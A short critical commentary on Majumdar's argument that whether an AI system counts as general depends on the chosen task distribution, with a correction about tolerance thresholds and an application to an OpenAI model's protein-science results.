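Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that nobody can say whether a system is general without first specifying a set of tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure success and what resources the system may use. In the proof, a system that is good at one task and bad at another passes if only the first task occurs and fails if only the second does. A system's average score over the worst possible task distribution is its score on its worst task, so a system that does perfectly on 999 tasks and scores zero on one gets zero by this standard.

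Majumdar also claims, too strongly, that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can make a system stop being general. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, Majumdar's proof requires a change of more than 5 percentage points. A smaller change is enough only for a system that already fails on nearly 5% of tasks.

The broader point is sound and applies to the protein results. OpenAI's internal model would count as highly competent at protein science if the list of tasks were mostly design, but not if it were mostly structure prediction. The no-free-lunch theorems give no basis for choosing between those lists.
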